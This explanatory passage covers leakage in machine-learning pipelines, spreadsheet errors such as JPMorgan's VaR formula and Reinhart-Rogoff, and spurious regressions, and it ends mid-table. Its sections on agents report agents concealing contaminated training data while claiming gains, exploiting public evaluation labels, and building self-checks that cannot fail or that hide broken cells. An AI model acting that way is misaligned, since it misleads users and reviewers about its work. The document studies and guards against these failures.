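In a dataset of 150 records, the random column most correlated with the outcome, out of 150, will have a correlation of about 0.23. If the pipeline searches all the records to find that column, the chance correlation includes the test records, so the column seems to predict them. If the pipeline searches only the training records, it may still pick a useless column, but that column's score on the test records should be close to chance.

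Some of the measured gap comes from a drop in the correct pipeline's score. On Sharma's dataset of iris flowers, leaky selection scored 4.94 points higher than correct selection, although models using the original four columns already scored 0.991. The gap could be that large only because the correct pipeline had selected noise columns, which lowered its score.

### Target encoding and small categories

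Many models take only numeric inputs, so an analyst has to convert columns such as postcode or branch into numbers. Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of its records. For example, a lender might replace each postcode with the share of borrowers there who defaulted.

Suppose a postcode has two borrowers, one in the training data who repaid and one in the test data. If the pipeline computes the default rate before the split, the postcode's number is 0 if the test borrower repaid and 0.5 if the test borrower defaulted. The model only has to learn that higher numbers mean more defaults, and it can read part of the answer from its own input. In general, with c records in the category, of which one is the test record with outcome y:

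encoded value = (sum of the other c − 1 outcomes + y) / c

The test record's own outcome has a weight of 1/c in its category's average, where c is the number of records in the category. In a postcode with 50 borrowers, the test borrower's default would raise the average by only 0.02. Analysts often pull the averages of small categories towards the overall average, which reduces the weight somewhat.

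Sharma tested this with a category unrelated to the outcome, so any systematic gain had to be false. The results for logistic regression follow.

| Records per category | Weight of the test outcome, before smoothing | Gain in AUROC, points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

The weight falls 25-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the gain falls only about tenfold. This is partly because the other records' outcomes add noise around the leaked one, and that noise also shrinks as the category grows. The gain is still largest in small categories, so columns with many rare values, such as customer IDs, product codes or small towns, are the ones to check first.

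### How far these sizes carry over

The ranking of the three harmful leaks is less firm than it looks in the table. Target encoding added 9.79 points on one dataset, a survey about extramarital affairs. Without that dataset, its average would be 1.36 points, and feature selection would rank first with 2.15. Four of the eight datasets were also so easy that a correct model scored above 0.98, which left little room for a leak to raise the score.

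In Roth's much larger collection, target encoding added 0.021 to AUROC on 1,208 datasets with categorical columns. This is close to Sharma's average, so the result may be general. Leaky feature selection added 0.001 on datasets with few columns, but 0.018 on those with more than one column for every ten records. Most of Sharma's datasets fall in the second group because of the added noise columns. On a table with 20 columns and 5,000 rows, this error should therefore have a much smaller effect than Sharma found.

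To get the true score, a reviewer has to rerun the pipeline without the leaks, because subtracting these averages from a suspicious score can't give it. When Roth put four leaks into the same pipeline, the combined rise in score was smaller than the sum of the separate rises in 91.8% of datasets.

Most of the effects are small, but two points can easily decide which of two pipelines an agent keeps.

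### The customer-churn benchmark

Leakage can add much more to a score in practice. A popular public dataset from IBM describes 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company, 26.5% of whom left. Predicting that everyone stays would be 73.5% accurate. Published studies often report more than 95%, and the most cited one reports 99.01%.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested one possible cause. Because fewer customers leave than stay, many analysts balance the data with SMOTE, a method that invents extra records of the rarer kind. It takes a customer a who left, finds a similar customer b who also left, and places a new one at a random point between them:

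new record = a + λ(b − a), with λ between 0 and 1

If the analyst invents records before splitting the data, an invented training record can lie between two real customers who end up in the test set. Roy found that 36.6% of the invented training records were built from at least one customer in the test set.

Roy ran ten kinds of model on 15 random splits, with SMOTE before or after the split. For comparison, the same models also ran with class weighting, which makes errors on departing customers count for more during training and invents no records. The table shows accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

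F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Applied | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | After the split | 0.768 | 0.579 |
| SMOTE | Before the split | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| Class weighting | After the split | 0.766 | 0.570 |
| Class weighting | Before the split | 0.767 | 0.572 |

Applying SMOTE before splitting the data raised F1 by 26 points, while applying class weighting before the split did not inflate it. Roy's headline figure of 13.1 points is half the SMOTE effect because it averages over both methods. On a dataset of bank customers, early SMOTE raised F1 by 30.5 points and early class weighting raised it by 0.02.

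Roy attributes the rise to the invented records that lie between real ones, but early SMOTE also changes the mix of customers in the test set. It adds 3,305 invented departures to the 1,869 real ones, so about 64% of the departing customers in the test set are invented, and departures make up half of the set. The averages in the table imply that the correct models caught about 60% of the customers who left and wrongly flagged about 17% of those who stayed. On a half-and-half test set, those rates would give an F1 of about 0.68, so the new mix alone would account for roughly 10 of the 26 points. Accuracy would have dropped to about 0.71 at those rates, but it rose to 0.84, so the invented records must also have been much easier to predict.

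Counting the customers who left would expose this error. If 26.5% of the company's customers left but half of those in the test set did, somebody has altered the test set.

None of this fully explains the 99.01%, because applying SMOTE before the split brought Roy's models to only 84% on average. Roy did not rerun the 99% study or claim that leakage caused its result. That study used a variant called SMOTE-ENN, which also deletes records whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. Doing this before the split would remove many of the hardest-to-classify customers from the test set, which could raise the score much further. Roy found that the most-cited studies' descriptions are consistent with resampling before the split but don't confirm it.

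### Contaminated training data in agents' work

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that made a similar error. It compared four training configurations and chose one that added 80 extra samples to the original 200. Validation accuracy was 75.00%, against 71.67% for the baseline, and the agent reported the improvement to the user. It did not mention that eight of the extra samples were slightly altered copies of validation records.

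When the agent worked with an added review step, it traced where the extra samples came from, found the eight copies and delivered the baseline instead. This was the safe choice, but it didn't show whether the copies caused the gain. Deleting them and retraining would have tested that directly. Both percentages could come from a validation set as small as 60 records, in which case the whole improvement would be two records.

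Pressure to raise a visible score seems to make such errors more common. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarizes a study in which users watched only the score on a public evaluation file and repeatedly pressed the agent to improve it. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, the researchers found 403 runs that exploited the file. Stronger models did this more often, and an explicit instruction not to use the public labels mostly stopped it. However, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that runs of AI Scientist v2, an automated research system, showed none of the kinds of leakage the paper had defined in advance.

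### Splitting first

The standard remedy is to split the records first, then fit every step on the training records alone. The pipeline computes its averages, medians, category rates and column rankings on the training records and applies them unchanged to the test records. If the analyst uses SMOTE, it adds records only to the training set. In cross-validation, the pipeline has to repeat these steps from scratch for each fold, the portion of the data held out in that round.

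Software can enforce the order. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has a Pipeline object that refits its steps on the training part of every fold, but it prevents leakage only from the steps inside it. If an agent ranks the columns on the full table and then passes the best 25 to a Pipeline, the held-out rows have already influenced which columns were chosen.

Target encoding needs one more precaution, because a training record's own outcome also enters its category average. Sharma's correct pipeline left that outcome out when it encoded the training records. A random split will also scatter copies already in the table across both parts, so the analyst has to find them before splitting and either delete them or keep matching copies in the same part.

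A negative control can detect some of these leaks. The analyst shuffles the outcomes in the raw table, so that no column can predict them, and reruns the entire pipeline. A sound pipeline should score an AUROC of about 0.5. A pipeline that selects columns or encodes categories using the full table will tend to score higher, because it can still find chance patterns in data that include the test records. The control will miss duplicate records that were in the table from the start, because shuffling gives the copies different outcomes.

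### Records that belong together

Splitting the data first does not prevent leakage if related records end up in both the training and test sets, as with the brain-wave segments described earlier. Baygin and colleagues' general rule is to split by whatever will be new when the model is in use. A model meant for new hospitals needs to be tested on hospitals with no records in the training set, and the estimate will be very uncertain if there are only a few hospitals.

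Splitting data by the wrong unit can reverse a comparison between two methods. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested methods for detecting false answers from language models, using a dataset with several questions about each scientist. On one set of answers from the model Mistral, a random split gave a neural-network detector an AUROC of 0.867 and a rival method 0.846. When all questions about the same scientist were kept on the same side of the split, the neural network fell to 0.681 and the rival only to 0.824. The random split contained no exact duplicates, and the preprocessing had been fitted on the training part, so a reviewer who checked for those two errors would have accepted the split and picked the worse detector.

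Sometimes no column identifies the groups of related records. *Refnd* (2026) studies peptides, short chains of amino acids that come in families with similar sequences. After a random split, a neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.729 with the measured values for the 1,494 test peptides that closely resembled a training peptide, and 0.498 for the 231 that did not. The overall score therefore mostly reflected the easier first group. The remedy is to measure similarity between records and keep close relatives on the same side of the split.

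Prasad and colleagues planted near-duplicates in their tasks for agents, which created this kind of overlap. They measured its effect by recomputing the score on another set of records, which the agent never saw.

### Records in time order

If a model will predict the future, the test records should come later than the training records. Roth compared random cross-validation with walk-forward testing, which trains on the earliest records, tests on the next block, adds that block to the training data and repeats. Walk-forward testing trains its first models on less data, which lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to leakage. Roth therefore also ran a version with the same training sizes but with the records in shuffled order.

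On 14 datasets with real timestamps, shuffling the data instead of keeping it in time order raised AUROC by an average of 0.023, though only 57% of the datasets showed any rise. The largest rise was 0.12, on a sample of 20,000 credit-card transactions, and it shrank to 0.013 on the full 284,000. On 92 currency datasets, which Roth included because past prices should be little help in predicting future ones, the difference was −0.006. Time order matters most where the process changes, as when fraudsters switch methods. But an analyst can rarely rule out such changes beforehand, and a time-ordered test takes little effort.

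### Nested validation

The remaining error is using the same held-out records both to choose a model and to report its score. Roth measured this by picking the best of 10 model configurations on the test data, which gave an AUROC 0.040 higher on average than picking one at random. Some of that gain is real, because some configurations are better than others. Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain was noise with around 1,900 records, but only 10% with 10,000.

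Nested validation separates choosing a model's settings from scoring the model by running one loop of cross-validation inside another. With five outer folds, the analyst sets one fold aside and runs the whole selection procedure on the other four, using cross-validation within them to choose the best settings and then refitting the model. The analyst then scores that model on the fold set aside, repeats the process for each outer fold and averages the five scores. Because the chosen settings may differ from fold to fold, the average describes the performance of the model-building procedure, not of one particular model. If records come in groups, both loops have to keep all the records from a group in the same fold.

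The drawback of nested cross-validation is computing time. Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as K₀(Kᵢ × m + 1), where K₀ and Kᵢ are the numbers of outer and inner folds and m is the number of candidate settings. Five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidates require 505 fits. They consider nested cross-validation unnecessary for a model that the analyst specified completely in advance and scored once on a large, untouched test set.

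An agent rarely specifies its model in advance, and its report may not make clear which records it used for what. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test of three AI auditors in which a report on a coding agent's work omitted a warning that the same validation set had been used for both model selection and final evaluation. All three auditors missed the omission. The code is the reliable place to check whether any decision came after the first look at the test score.

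## Spreadsheet errors that made the result look better

People judge most spreadsheets by whether the totals look plausible, the balance sheet balances, or a risk figure stays under its limit, because they have no test set or fit metric. An error can help a spreadsheet pass any of these checks. In the two best-known cases where people made such errors, others later examined the calculations and worked out what had gone wrong.

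### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank measured the office's risk partly with value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty.

According to the March 2013 report on the trades by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, growth in the office's VaR pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for several days in a row in January 2012. At the end of that month, the office switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million.

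The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next by hand. One step measured how much default rates, as implied by market prices, had changed since the previous reading. The analyst who designed the model meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum:

intended change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

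calculated change = (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate moves from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 10/105, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet's formula gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every change comes out at exactly half its proper size, and so does the volatility, the standard deviation of those changes. For a simple position with normally distributed losses:

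VaR = 1.645 × daily volatility × value of the position

A $1 billion position with a daily volatility of 4% has a VaR of about $66 million. Halving the volatility halves the VaR to about $33 million. A chart of the halved changes would have looked normal, because it would have had the same peaks and troughs as the correct chart, at half the scale.

The formula error probably doesn't explain the whole drop in VaR from $132 million to $66 million, although both involve a factor of two. In its January 2013 report, JPMorgan's management task force concluded that the error probably lowered the VaR but could not say by how much, partly because it was unclear whether the error affected every instrument. The new model was also designed differently from the old one, and would probably have given a lower figure even with the right formula.

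The traders gained most from the lower number, because it ended the breach of the limit and left them room to add to their positions, which they did. According to the task force, a trader responsible for the portfolio had asked for a new model because he thought the old one overstated the risk. The bank also needed a new model to meet changing capital rules. The analyst who built the new model had never built a VaR model.

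A separate Model Review Group had to approve the model, and did so on January 30, 2012. The group knew that the calculation depended on manual work in spreadsheets and accepted a promise to automate it later. The task force found some evidence that the group had hurried its review under pressure from the office, and that it may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws as a result.

The group also did only limited back-testing, which compares past VaR figures with the gains and losses that followed. Back-testing was the check most likely to have exposed a halved volatility. Losses exceed a correct VaR on about 5% of days. If the volatility is halved and losses are normally distributed, they exceed it on about 21% of days, or about 12 times in 60 trading days instead of the expected 3. But the task force could not establish when the wrong formula entered the spreadsheets. If it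 was after the approval, even a thorough review in January would have missed it, and only repeated testing of the version in daily use would have caught it.

In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The spreadsheet error was one of many failures behind the loss. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012, so managers had warnings from other measures and did not act on them.

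### Reinhart and Rogoff's growth averages

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt" in 2010. In one part, they grouped the annual records of 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 by government debt as a share of GDP, and reported average growth in each group. Growth was modestly lower in the middle groups than in the lowest-debt group, but fell to −0.1% where debt was above 90% of GDP. Pollin, who later criticized the paper, lists the US congressman Paul Ryan, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn among the policymakers who cited it in the debate over austerity.

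Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, recalculated the averages, working from the original spreadsheet.

| Government debt, share of GDP | Published average growth | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

Growth is still lower above 90%, but the drop from the group below is 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.9 in the published version.

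Part of the difference came from a mistake in the formula for the average, which covered rows 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet although the countries ran down to row 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In the highest-debt group, the omission that mattered was Belgium, which had spent 25 years with debt above 90% of GDP and averaged 2.6% growth in those years.

The other two differences came from choices that the two sides still disagreed about. Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation excluded some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when those countries had high debt and mostly grew well. It also gave each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above 90%. Herndon and colleagues gave each year equal weight.

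Their decomposition shows what each step does to average growth in the top group.

| Applied to the complete data | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 2.2% |
| Omitted rows only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years and equal weight for each country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

A small transcription error accounts for the last tenth of a point, down to −0.1%.

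Each step alone lowers the result by 0.3 points, but together they lower it by 2.2, mainly because of New Zealand. Its growth averaged 2.6% over its five years above 90%, but the exclusions left only one of those years, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. Under equal weighting by country, that one year counted as much as Britain's 19 years at 2.4%. The seven remaining countries had averages of 2.9, 2.4, 1.0, 0.7, −7.6, 2.4 and −2.0, for an overall average of about zero. Putting Belgium back raises the result only to 0.3%, so the famous spreadsheet error was a minor part of the problem.

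Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the omitted rows but denied excluding data selectively. They said they had not yet added the missing early data to their dataset when they wrote the paper. They defended weighting countries equally, arguing that a few countries with long periods of high debt would otherwise dominate the average. They pointed out that their 2010 paper had reported a median of 1.6% for the same group, and their later work with Vincent Reinhart had found growth about 1.2 points lower during long periods of high debt.

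The argument for equal weighting is reasonable, and with complete data the choice of weighting makes little difference (1.9% against 2.2%). But equal weighting works badly when a country's average rests on a single year. The medians and the later work support the milder claim that growth tends to be lower when debt is high, but not a collapse in growth at 90%. Neither shows whether high debt causes low growth or the reverse.

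Reinhart and Rogoff's table reported averages, so there was no measure of fit, such as R², to improve. Omitting the rows made an existing pattern sharper, and a sharp pattern is easier to believe and remember than a gentle one. The same could happen when an agent tries several ways of grouping a table and looks for the clearest result.

### Workbooks built by AI agents

The most detailed evidence on agents' spreadsheets comes from *MBABench-2.0*, which has 101 tasks from fields such as company valuation, lending and personal finance. The agent receives a workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions, and has to build the financial model itself. The tasks would take an experienced modeler up to 33 hours. Experts wrote the tasks and a solution for each, and an attempt counts as accurate only if every answer matches the solution.

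The test covered more than 20 agents, with one recorded attempt per task. The most accurate agent got all the numbers right on 59% of tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and on 45% of tasks in the hardest group. To pass, a workbook also had to meet nearly all of a long list of quality criteria, such as keeping typed-in numbers out of formulas, and the highest pass rate was 16%.

This pass rate is probably too high. A language model graded 109 of the 129 criteria. When experts graded 12 of the same attempts by hand, the model had missed about 11% of the violations they found. The accuracy results don't have this problem, because a fixed rule compares the answers.

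*MBABench-2.0* also scores each workbook on the criteria it meets, but this score can be misleading. An agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50%, because many criteria concern structure and formatting, and the input file already meets them.

The causes of wrong answers, across all agents, were as follows.

| Cause | Share of inaccurate attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
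| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Left a committed credit line unused and repaid debt only from cash |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
| Wrong implementation | 11% | Modeled 45 quarterly loan payments when there were 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Let a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

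Some of these errors make a business look better than it is. Leaving out the 46th loan payment lowers the apparent cost of the loan. Another agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it, so any such income would make the company seem to have beaten its budget. The customer share that exceeded 100% made the estimated market about 50 times too large.

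The benchmark sorts errors by cause, so its results don't show how many made the business look better than it was. It also doesn't test whether a reviewer would prefer the wrong workbook to a correct one. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that wrong workbooks are common and often look finished. On the harder tasks, inaccurate workbooks were generally still complete and well structured.

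In one task, agents had to forecast a company's accounts for every day over ten years, value the company and answer 130 questions. Only one agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, answered them all correctly. On a question about how much cash had moved through a capital account, seven others reported the account's balance, 933.6 million, instead of the correct 26.4 million. Both figures are real quantities from the same financial model, so the mistake is hard to notice without rereading the question.

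The valuation has four steps, and skipping any one of them still gives a reasonable-looking number. For example, Excel's standard present-value function would value the company as of the end of 2026, but the task asks for its value on July 20, 2027. The result omits 201 days of growth in value but still has the right order of magnitude.

### Checks that cannot fail

Many agents add checks to their own workbooks, and a row of cells marked "OK" is reassuring. *MBABench-2.0* found that these checks often compare the agent's calculations only with each other. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. An average always lies within that range, so the check would have passed for any company.

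In other workbooks the summary of the checks was faulty. Grok 4.6 used this formula to report whether anything had failed:

IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30, "FAIL") = 0, "OK", "FAIL")

The formula counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL". If a broken check shows an error such as #VALUE! instead, the formula doesn't count it and the summary still shows "OK". Dozens of workbooks by several agents had summary flags that showed "OK" despite broken checks. A safer formula counts the cells that contain "OK" and compares the total with the expected number of checks.

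Balance checks can be empty in the same way. A balance sheet has to satisfy assets = liabilities + equity. Suppose a model has assets of 500, liabilities of 320 and equity of 170, which leaves a gap of 10. An agent can close the gap with a line called "other liabilities":

other liabilities = assets − liabilities − equity

check = assets − (liabilities + equity + other liabilities) = 0

The second line is always zero because the first line defines the new entry as the gap. The workbook now balances and looks better than the version that showed an error of 10, but the cause of the gap is still there. Accountants call such an entry a plug. *MBABench-2.0* does not report how often agents use one.

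In a well-built model, the cash on the balance sheet comes from the cash-flow statement, so checking that the sheet balances compares figures that the model calculated separately. The check can still miss errors that affect both sides equally. If an agent enters a 5,000 salary twice, cash will be 5,000 too low, but so will profit and therefore equity (ignoring tax), and the sheet will still balance.

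Typed-in constants cause a different problem, because the number in the cell can be right. *MBABench* (2026), an earlier benchmark of financial spreadsheet tasks, found that agents typed numbers into cells where formulas belonged. The numbers were typically correct, which suggests that the agents had calculated them elsewhere, so checking them against the answer key would not reveal the problem. But if the user later raises the interest rate from 5% to 8%, a result that should change stays the same, and a risky plan can look safe under every scenario the user tries.

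### Which checks work

Independent recalculation means computing the result again from the source data and the written instructions, without reusing the workbook's formulas. Reinhart and Rogoff's critics did this and exposed the disputed choices as well as the mistake, because anyone who recalculates an average has to decide how to weight it. The recalculation has to start from the instructions because an agent that only rewrites its own formulas in Python will probably repeat any misreading and get the same wrong result.

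A full recalculation takes time, but a test with known inputs can take a minute. Entering 100 and 110 into JPMorgan's spreadsheet would have exposed the faulty formula, because the correct result is 9.5%. The inputs must be chosen so that the error changes the result. If a tester had given every country in Reinhart and Rogoff's table a growth rate of 2%, the formula would have returned 2% with or without the missing rows. Setting Belgium to 20% and the other 19 countries to zero would have revealed the error, because the correct average is 1% and the faulty formula returns 0%.

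Changing one input at a time also reveals typed-in constants. If raising the interest rate doesn't change the interest payments, someone has typed a number over a formula or broken a link.

In the simplest check, formula-range inspection, the reviewer looks at the first and last cell that each total or average covers and compares the number of cells with the number of records. Reinhart and Rogoff's formula covered 15 rows in a table of 20 countries. People can easily make this kind of error when they add rows below an existing formula. A script can easily find it if given the expected number of records.

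Reconciliation means comparing counts and totals in the workbook with those in the source. The complete data on growth and debt contain 110 country-years with debt above 90% of GDP, but the published average used only 71. Comparing these counts would have revealed the missing rows and the excluded years without anyone reading a formula. It would not have revealed the weighting, because weighting doesn't change the number of records.

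Totals also have to match at the level that matters to the user. *MBABench-2.0* gives the example of a $100 daily cost, which should total $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. A model that divides the yearly $36,500 evenly shows $3,041.67 for every month. The yearly total still matches the source, so a reviewer who checks only that total will miss that all twelve monthly figures are wrong.

### How many errors people find

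Reading a spreadsheet carefully, the most common advice for finding errors, helps less than people expect. Much of the evidence comes from Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. In his 1999 experiment, people who inspected a spreadsheet alone caught 63% of its errors, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016). In a 1993 experiment, the figure was 56%. Certified accountants in the 1993 experiment did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007).

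Researchers often plant the errors in such experiments themselves, and planted errors might be easier or harder to find than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) therefore used errors that people had made while building spreadsheets. The inspectors did not know whether their spreadsheet contained any errors. They found 54 of 97, again 56%. They found only 48% of the errors classed as mistakes, where the builder had planned the wrong calculation rather than slipped while carrying out the right one. Mistakes are the errors closest to the misreadings and poor judgments that now dominate the strongest agents' failures.

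In the same experiment, two auditing programs, which scan a workbook for suspicious formulas, were almost useless. They also tended to catch the kinds of error that people were already good at catching. The programs were much simpler than current language models, so the result is weak evidence about how well an AI agent would review a workbook.

*Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that individuals find 50% to 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams find up to 80%. Nearly all the gain is in the kinds of error that individuals find hardest. The paper recommends sessions of no more than about two hours, because people find fewer errors when they hurry and long sessions are tiring. The inspection begins with the spreadsheet's author explaining what it is supposed to do, because otherwise the team can't tell a missing requirement from a deliberate choice.

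*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) called cell-by-cell inspection by a group the only method research had shown to work, and warned that even this exhausting process catches only about 80% of errors. If a workbook has five errors and a team has an independent 80% chance of finding each, the team will find all five about a third of the time. One person with a 60% chance of finding each error will find all five about 8% of the time.

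*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* notes, from studies going back to the 1980s, that organizations rarely inspect spreadsheets this closely. Agents make the shortage of inspection worse because they can produce a large workbook much faster than a team can read it. A reviewer with an hour will usually learn more from testing a few known inputs and reconciling the totals than from reading as many cells as possible.

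## Regressions that fit well and answer the wrong question

Even when the columns were available in time, the formulas cover the right rows and the score holds up on held-out data, a regression can mislead its user by answering a different question from the one they asked. In one textbook example, unrelated series seem closely linked because they all drift over time. In another, the analyst adds a variable that the treatment changes, which improves the fit but makes the treatment's estimated effect disappear.

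### Unrelated series that drift

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step. Some market prices and many economic series behave roughly like this. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated unrelated random walks of 50 periods. They regressed one walk on one to five others, with 100 runs for each number of predictors, and then repeated this with the changes from one period to the next. A valid test at the 5% level would find a relationship in about 5% of runs.

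| Unrelated predictors | Levels: runs that seemed significant | Levels: average adjusted R² | Levels: runs with adjusted R² above 0.7 | Changes: runs that seemed significant | Changes: average adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 5% | 8% | 0.004 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 8% | 4% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 25% | 2% | −0.007 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 34% | 10% | 0.006 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 37% | 6% | 0.012 |

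The adjustment to R² is meant to remove the benefit of useless predictors. It does so in regressions on changes but makes little difference in regressions on levels, because it assumes that the records are independent.

On average, about 61% of a long random walk's variance comes from a single slow rise or fall across the whole period. Two walks that both happen to rise will therefore correlate strongly, and a rising walk and a falling one will correlate just as strongly but negatively. The table's 50 rows contain only a few independent movements, much as the 600 brain-wave segments came from only 30 people.

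The series don't have to be exact random walks. Granger and Newbold applied a formula from the statistician Maurice Kendall to two unrelated series that each retain 90% of their previous value. With 20 observations, the expected R² is 0.47.

Holding out a random fifth of the periods doesn't help, because each test period lies between training periods and the same accidental line fits both. Holding out the last fifth is a better test, because the two walks usually stop moving together after the fitting period, which makes the predictions wrong.

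### Why a longer series makes it worse

More data normally protect an analyst against chance patterns. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that here the usual test statistics grow without limit as the series gets longer. With one predictor, the t-statistic, which is the estimated slope divided by its standard error, depends only on the correlation r and the number of periods n:

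t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

When two variables are unrelated and the records are independent of each other, r shrinks about as fast as √n grows, so t stays small. Between unrelated random walks, r does not shrink. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) credits Phillips with showing that its distribution stays spread over the whole range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.5 gives a t of 4.0 with 50 periods and 25.8 with 2,000, so the same chance correlation looks far more convincing in the longer series.

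Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 5,000 pairs of unrelated walks at each length. The squared correlation, which equals R² with one predictor, averaged 0.24 for walks of 100, 500 and 2,000 periods. At 2,000 periods, 40% of the pairs had a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5.

Xie and Zhu found that switching from ordinary correlation to a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, doesn't solve the problem. The standard tests for the two common rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, gave false positives for about 94% of unrelated pairs. A companion paper, *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026), describes the same failure for distance correlation, which can also detect curved relationships.

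Shuffling the outcomes and rerunning the analysis, the negative control recommended earlier for prediction pipelines, is misleading here. Shuffling destroys the drift in the series, so the shuffled versions barely correlate with anything and the original correlation looks extraordinary by comparison. Xie and Zhu prove that a test calibrated by unrestricted shuffling will find a relationship between unrelated random walks almost every time as the series get longer.

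### Exposing a spurious regression

The evidence is in the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures how much each residual resembles the one before it:

d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ²

Here eₜ is the residual in period t. If the residuals are independent, the difference between two consecutive residuals has twice the variance of a single residual, so d is about 2. If the residuals drift, consecutive residuals are nearly equal and d is close to 0. With one predictor, d averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's regressions on levels and 2.00 in those on changes.

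Unlike the t-statistic, the Durbin-Watson statistic d becomes more informative as the series gets longer. Giles (2015), in *Illustrating spurious regressions*, credits Phillips with proving that d converges to zero in a spurious regression. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives an example with two unrelated series, where R² looks attractive and the t-values are high, but d is 0.038.

The common rule of thumb, to suspect any regression whose R² is larger than its d, is too lenient. Granger and Newbold's average regression with one unrelated predictor would pass, with an adjusted R² of 0.26 and a d of 0.32. With five unrelated predictors the figures are 0.59 and 0.88, so an agent that keeps adding drifting series will see both numbers improve. Granger and Newbold were stricter, concluding that strongly autocorrelated residuals mean the equation is misspecified, whatever its R².

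Granger and Newbold provisionally recommended differencing, which means regressing the change in one series on the changes in the others. They cite a regression of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and autonomous expenditure, which is spending that doesn't depend on current income. Switching from levels to changes lowered the adjusted R² from 0.99 to −0.03 and raised the Durbin-Watson statistic, d, from 0.59 to 2.21. But when they added independent noise to their random walks, tests on the changes still found false relationships in 7% to 13% of runs.

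Differencing can also hide a real relationship. Suppose x is a random walk whose steps have a variance of 1, and y equals x plus independent noise with a variance of 4. Over 200 periods, a regression on the levels typically has an R² of about 0.85, which correctly reflects how closely y follows x. Differencing doubles the noise variance to 8, so the changes in y have a variance of 9, of which x accounts for only 1. The R² on the changes is therefore 0.11.

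Econometricians call series like these cointegrated. Each one drifts, but some combination of them (here y − x) does not. The best-known cointegration test, by Robert Engle and Clive Granger, regresses y on x and then asks whether the residuals tend to return to zero:

eₜ − eₜ₋₁ = γeₜ₋₁ + error

If γ is clearly negative, gaps between the two series tend to close, and the relationship between the levels is probably real. If γ could be zero, the gap may be drifting too, and the analyst should not trust the regression on the levels. The t-statistic for γ has to fall below about −3.3, rather than the −1.6 required in an ordinary one-sided test. The limit is stricter partly because fitting the regression already makes the gap look as small as possible.

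An agent may instead subtract a straight-line trend from each series and wrongly treat the problem as solved, even though a random walk has no fixed trend to subtract. According to *Trends versus random walks time series analysis* (1988), standard F tests are poor at distinguishing a fixed trend from a random walk, but the Durbin–Watson statistic remains useful.

### A variable that the treatment changes

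The second example comes from Richard McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking*. A grower treats half of the plants against fungus and wants to know how much growth the treatment adds. The treatment cuts the chance of fungus from 0.5 to 0.1 and does nothing else. Fungus costs a plant 3 units of growth:

growth = 5 − 3 × fungus + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1

true effect of treatment = 3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.2

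With 100 plants in each group, the averages work out as follows.

| | Without fungus | With fungus | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
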